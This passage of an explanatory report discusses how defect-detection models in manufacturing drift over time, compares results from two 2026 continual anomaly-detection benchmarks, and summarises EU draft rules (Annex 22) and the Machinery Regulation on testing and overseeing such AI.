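A test measures the miss rate only under the conditions on the day of the test. The rate can drift afterward as lamps dim, lenses get dirty, tools wear and suppliers change their materials, even if nobody changes the software.

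Drift that makes good parts look odd is easy to notice because false rejects rise. The more dangerous kind makes defects harder to see. A lens that slowly loses focus can smooth away fine cracks, along with the harmless marks that cause false rejects, so the inspection may seem to improve. The installed model normally rejects about 60 parts in every 10,000. A fall to 30 would be almost four standard deviations, and staff should investigate it as seriously as a rise. (A control chart of the reject rate would show both.)

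Zanon Diaz and colleagues use software that compares image features from each batch with those of earlier good parts, using the Mahalanobis distance. Staff review the images if a batch differs. This can reveal a change in lighting or material, but not 20 severe defects among a million parts, because they hardly affect a batch's average.

When conditions change, a factory may want to update its detector. Two benchmarks from 2026 test detectors that learn continually, in stages.

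Weatherly and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge*, simulated drift by altering photographs of magnetic tiles in ten increasingly strong steps. They ran one series with changes in colour and brightness, one with blur, and one with geometric changes such as rotation and shear. At each step the detectors learned only from good tiles. After the last step, Weatherly and Lin tested them on all ten.

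The table shows three of the six detectors. PatchCore kept 100 images from each earlier step to learn from again, which researchers call replay. UCAD was designed for continual learning. Weatherly and Lin's own detector, DINOSaur, resembles PatchCore but compares each patch only with patches from nearby positions, and it keeps a separate memory for each step.

| Detector | Colour: AUROC | Colour: missed | Blur: AUROC | Blur: missed | Geometry: AUROC | Geometry: missed |
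|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSaur | 92.8% | 13.9% | 89.1% | 32.4% | 51.9% | 95.0% |
| PatchCore | 83.6% | 47.0% | 83.2% | 31.5% | 50.9% | 95.8% |
| UCAD | 56.6% | 85.9% | 58.2% | 86.3% | 48.0% | 89.3% |

The miss rates are more worrying than the AUROC figures. After blurring, DINOSaur still ranked the tiles fairly well but missed about a third of the defective ones at its fixed threshold. Under geometric changes, every detector performed close to chance, although each had trained on good tiles with the same changes. Rotating or shifting a picture leaves blank areas at its edges. Weatherly and Lin found that these areas spoiled their pixel scores, and the same areas may have affected the image scores too. The result might therefore exaggerate how much a slightly misaligned camera would harm detection.

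The threshold was the 97.5th percentile of the training scores, which should reject about 2.5% of good parts. In a separate test, where the detectors learned the 15 products in MVTec AD one after another, DINOSaur caught 99.1% of defects but classified only 82.9% of images correctly. Given the mix of good and defective images, it must have rejected roughly 60% of the good ones. A threshold based on training images can be far off on new ones, even without drift.

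*InCLAD* (Marcjan, Wilk-Kołodziejczyk and Corizzo, 2026) tested whether detectors forget old products as they learn new ones. It used 17 sequences built from five public datasets, training detectors on good images of one component at a time and testing them on every component seen so far. All nine detectors ran on the 15 sequences that stayed within one dataset, but only the best three ran on the two that mixed datasets. Across the 15 single-dataset sequences, the average AUROC was 58.8% with ordinary training and 73.7% when the detectors used replay or kept a separate memory for each component. With these methods, the average was 76.4% when easy components came first and 70.8% when hard ones did.

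With separate memories, a defect that makes one product resemble another could look normal, because some of the adapted detectors compare a part with every memory and use the one that gives the lowest anomaly score. A factory usually knows which product is on the line, so it should set the software to use that product's memory.

Neither benchmark reproduces real drift, in which conditions change without warning. Both also assume a supply of parts known to be good. If a mould slowly cracks and leaves a longer mark on each batch, a detector that retrains on recently accepted parts may learn to accept the mark. Marcjan and colleagues warn that continual systems can accumulate errors, and they recommend human checks and regular audits of recent production. A factory should also keep a fixed set of real defects and run every updated model on it before use.

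### Draft rules for AI in medicine manufacturing

The most detailed official text on testing AI in manufacturing is a draft annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice for medicines. The European Commission wrote it with PIC/S, an international group of medicine inspectorates, and consulted on it from July to October 2025. The European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected a final version by the end of that year. According to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026.

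PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers models in uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. It asks companies to:

- divide the possible inputs into subgroups, for example by type and severity of defect
- include all common and rare variations in the test data, with enough examples in each subgroup for adequate statistical confidence
- have the labels verified, for instance by several experts or a laboratory test
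- keep test data, and normally the physical objects behind them, separate from training
- set acceptance criteria before the test, at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces

These are good rules, and the one about subgroups would prevent a model from passing on its average alone. But the draft doesn't say how much confidence is adequate. A company that chose 99% detection at 95% confidence would need those 299 examples of a defect that occurs at 20 ppm. The draft also advises against generating test data, for example with generative AI, unless the company can fully justify it. It doesn't mention seeding defects in physical parts, which may be the only practical way to test for a very rare fault.

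To compare a model with the process it replaces, a company has to measure how many defects its current inspectors miss. People miss more defects when defects are rare, so the result depends on how common they are in the test. The fairest comparison would be to plant defects in the inspectors' ordinary work, as in the experiment with radiologists, and give the same parts to the model.

The draft says the company should consider having a model return "undecided" when it has very low confidence in a result. This is sensible, but it won't catch the misses in which the model is confident, which were the large majority of misses in Dong and colleagues' test on surface images.

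The draft also requires regular monitoring of the model's performance and of drift in its inputs. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online of why such reviews have to look at groups of results. A company used AI to rate the risk of problems reported at its sites, and staff approved every rating. They noticed that one site never got a "high" only after they grouped several months of ratings by site. The model had learned from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and some of its problems should have been rated high.

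The draft applies only to models that stop learning before use and give the same output for the same input. It says generative AI should not be used in critical applications. The agency held a workshop in June and July 2026, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency was reassessing this exclusion, so the final text could be less strict.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It covers software sold separately as a safety component, meaning software that helps carry out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure would endanger people.

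A camera that rejects scratched or cracked parts would usually not meet this definition, because it checks the product rather than protecting people from the machine. A camera that looks for cracks in a grinding wheel and stops the machine before the wheel breaks could meet it. The regulation also excludes cars and many aircraft parts, which have their own safety laws, so it would not have governed the inspection of the Bolt's cells.

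A European Parliament summary lists safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" among six categories that need assessment by an independent body. Control systems with such behaviour must also allow recording of the data behind their safety decisions, and the data must be available for a year. A year may be too short to investigate a fault that takes several years to cause an accident.

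The detailed requirements for AI in machinery don't exist yet. An amending law moved most of the rules for machinery out of the EU's AI Act. It was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Under the text from the Council of the European Union (2026), the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can rely on relevant technical standards written for the AI Act. EUROGIP, a French workplace safety body, notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.
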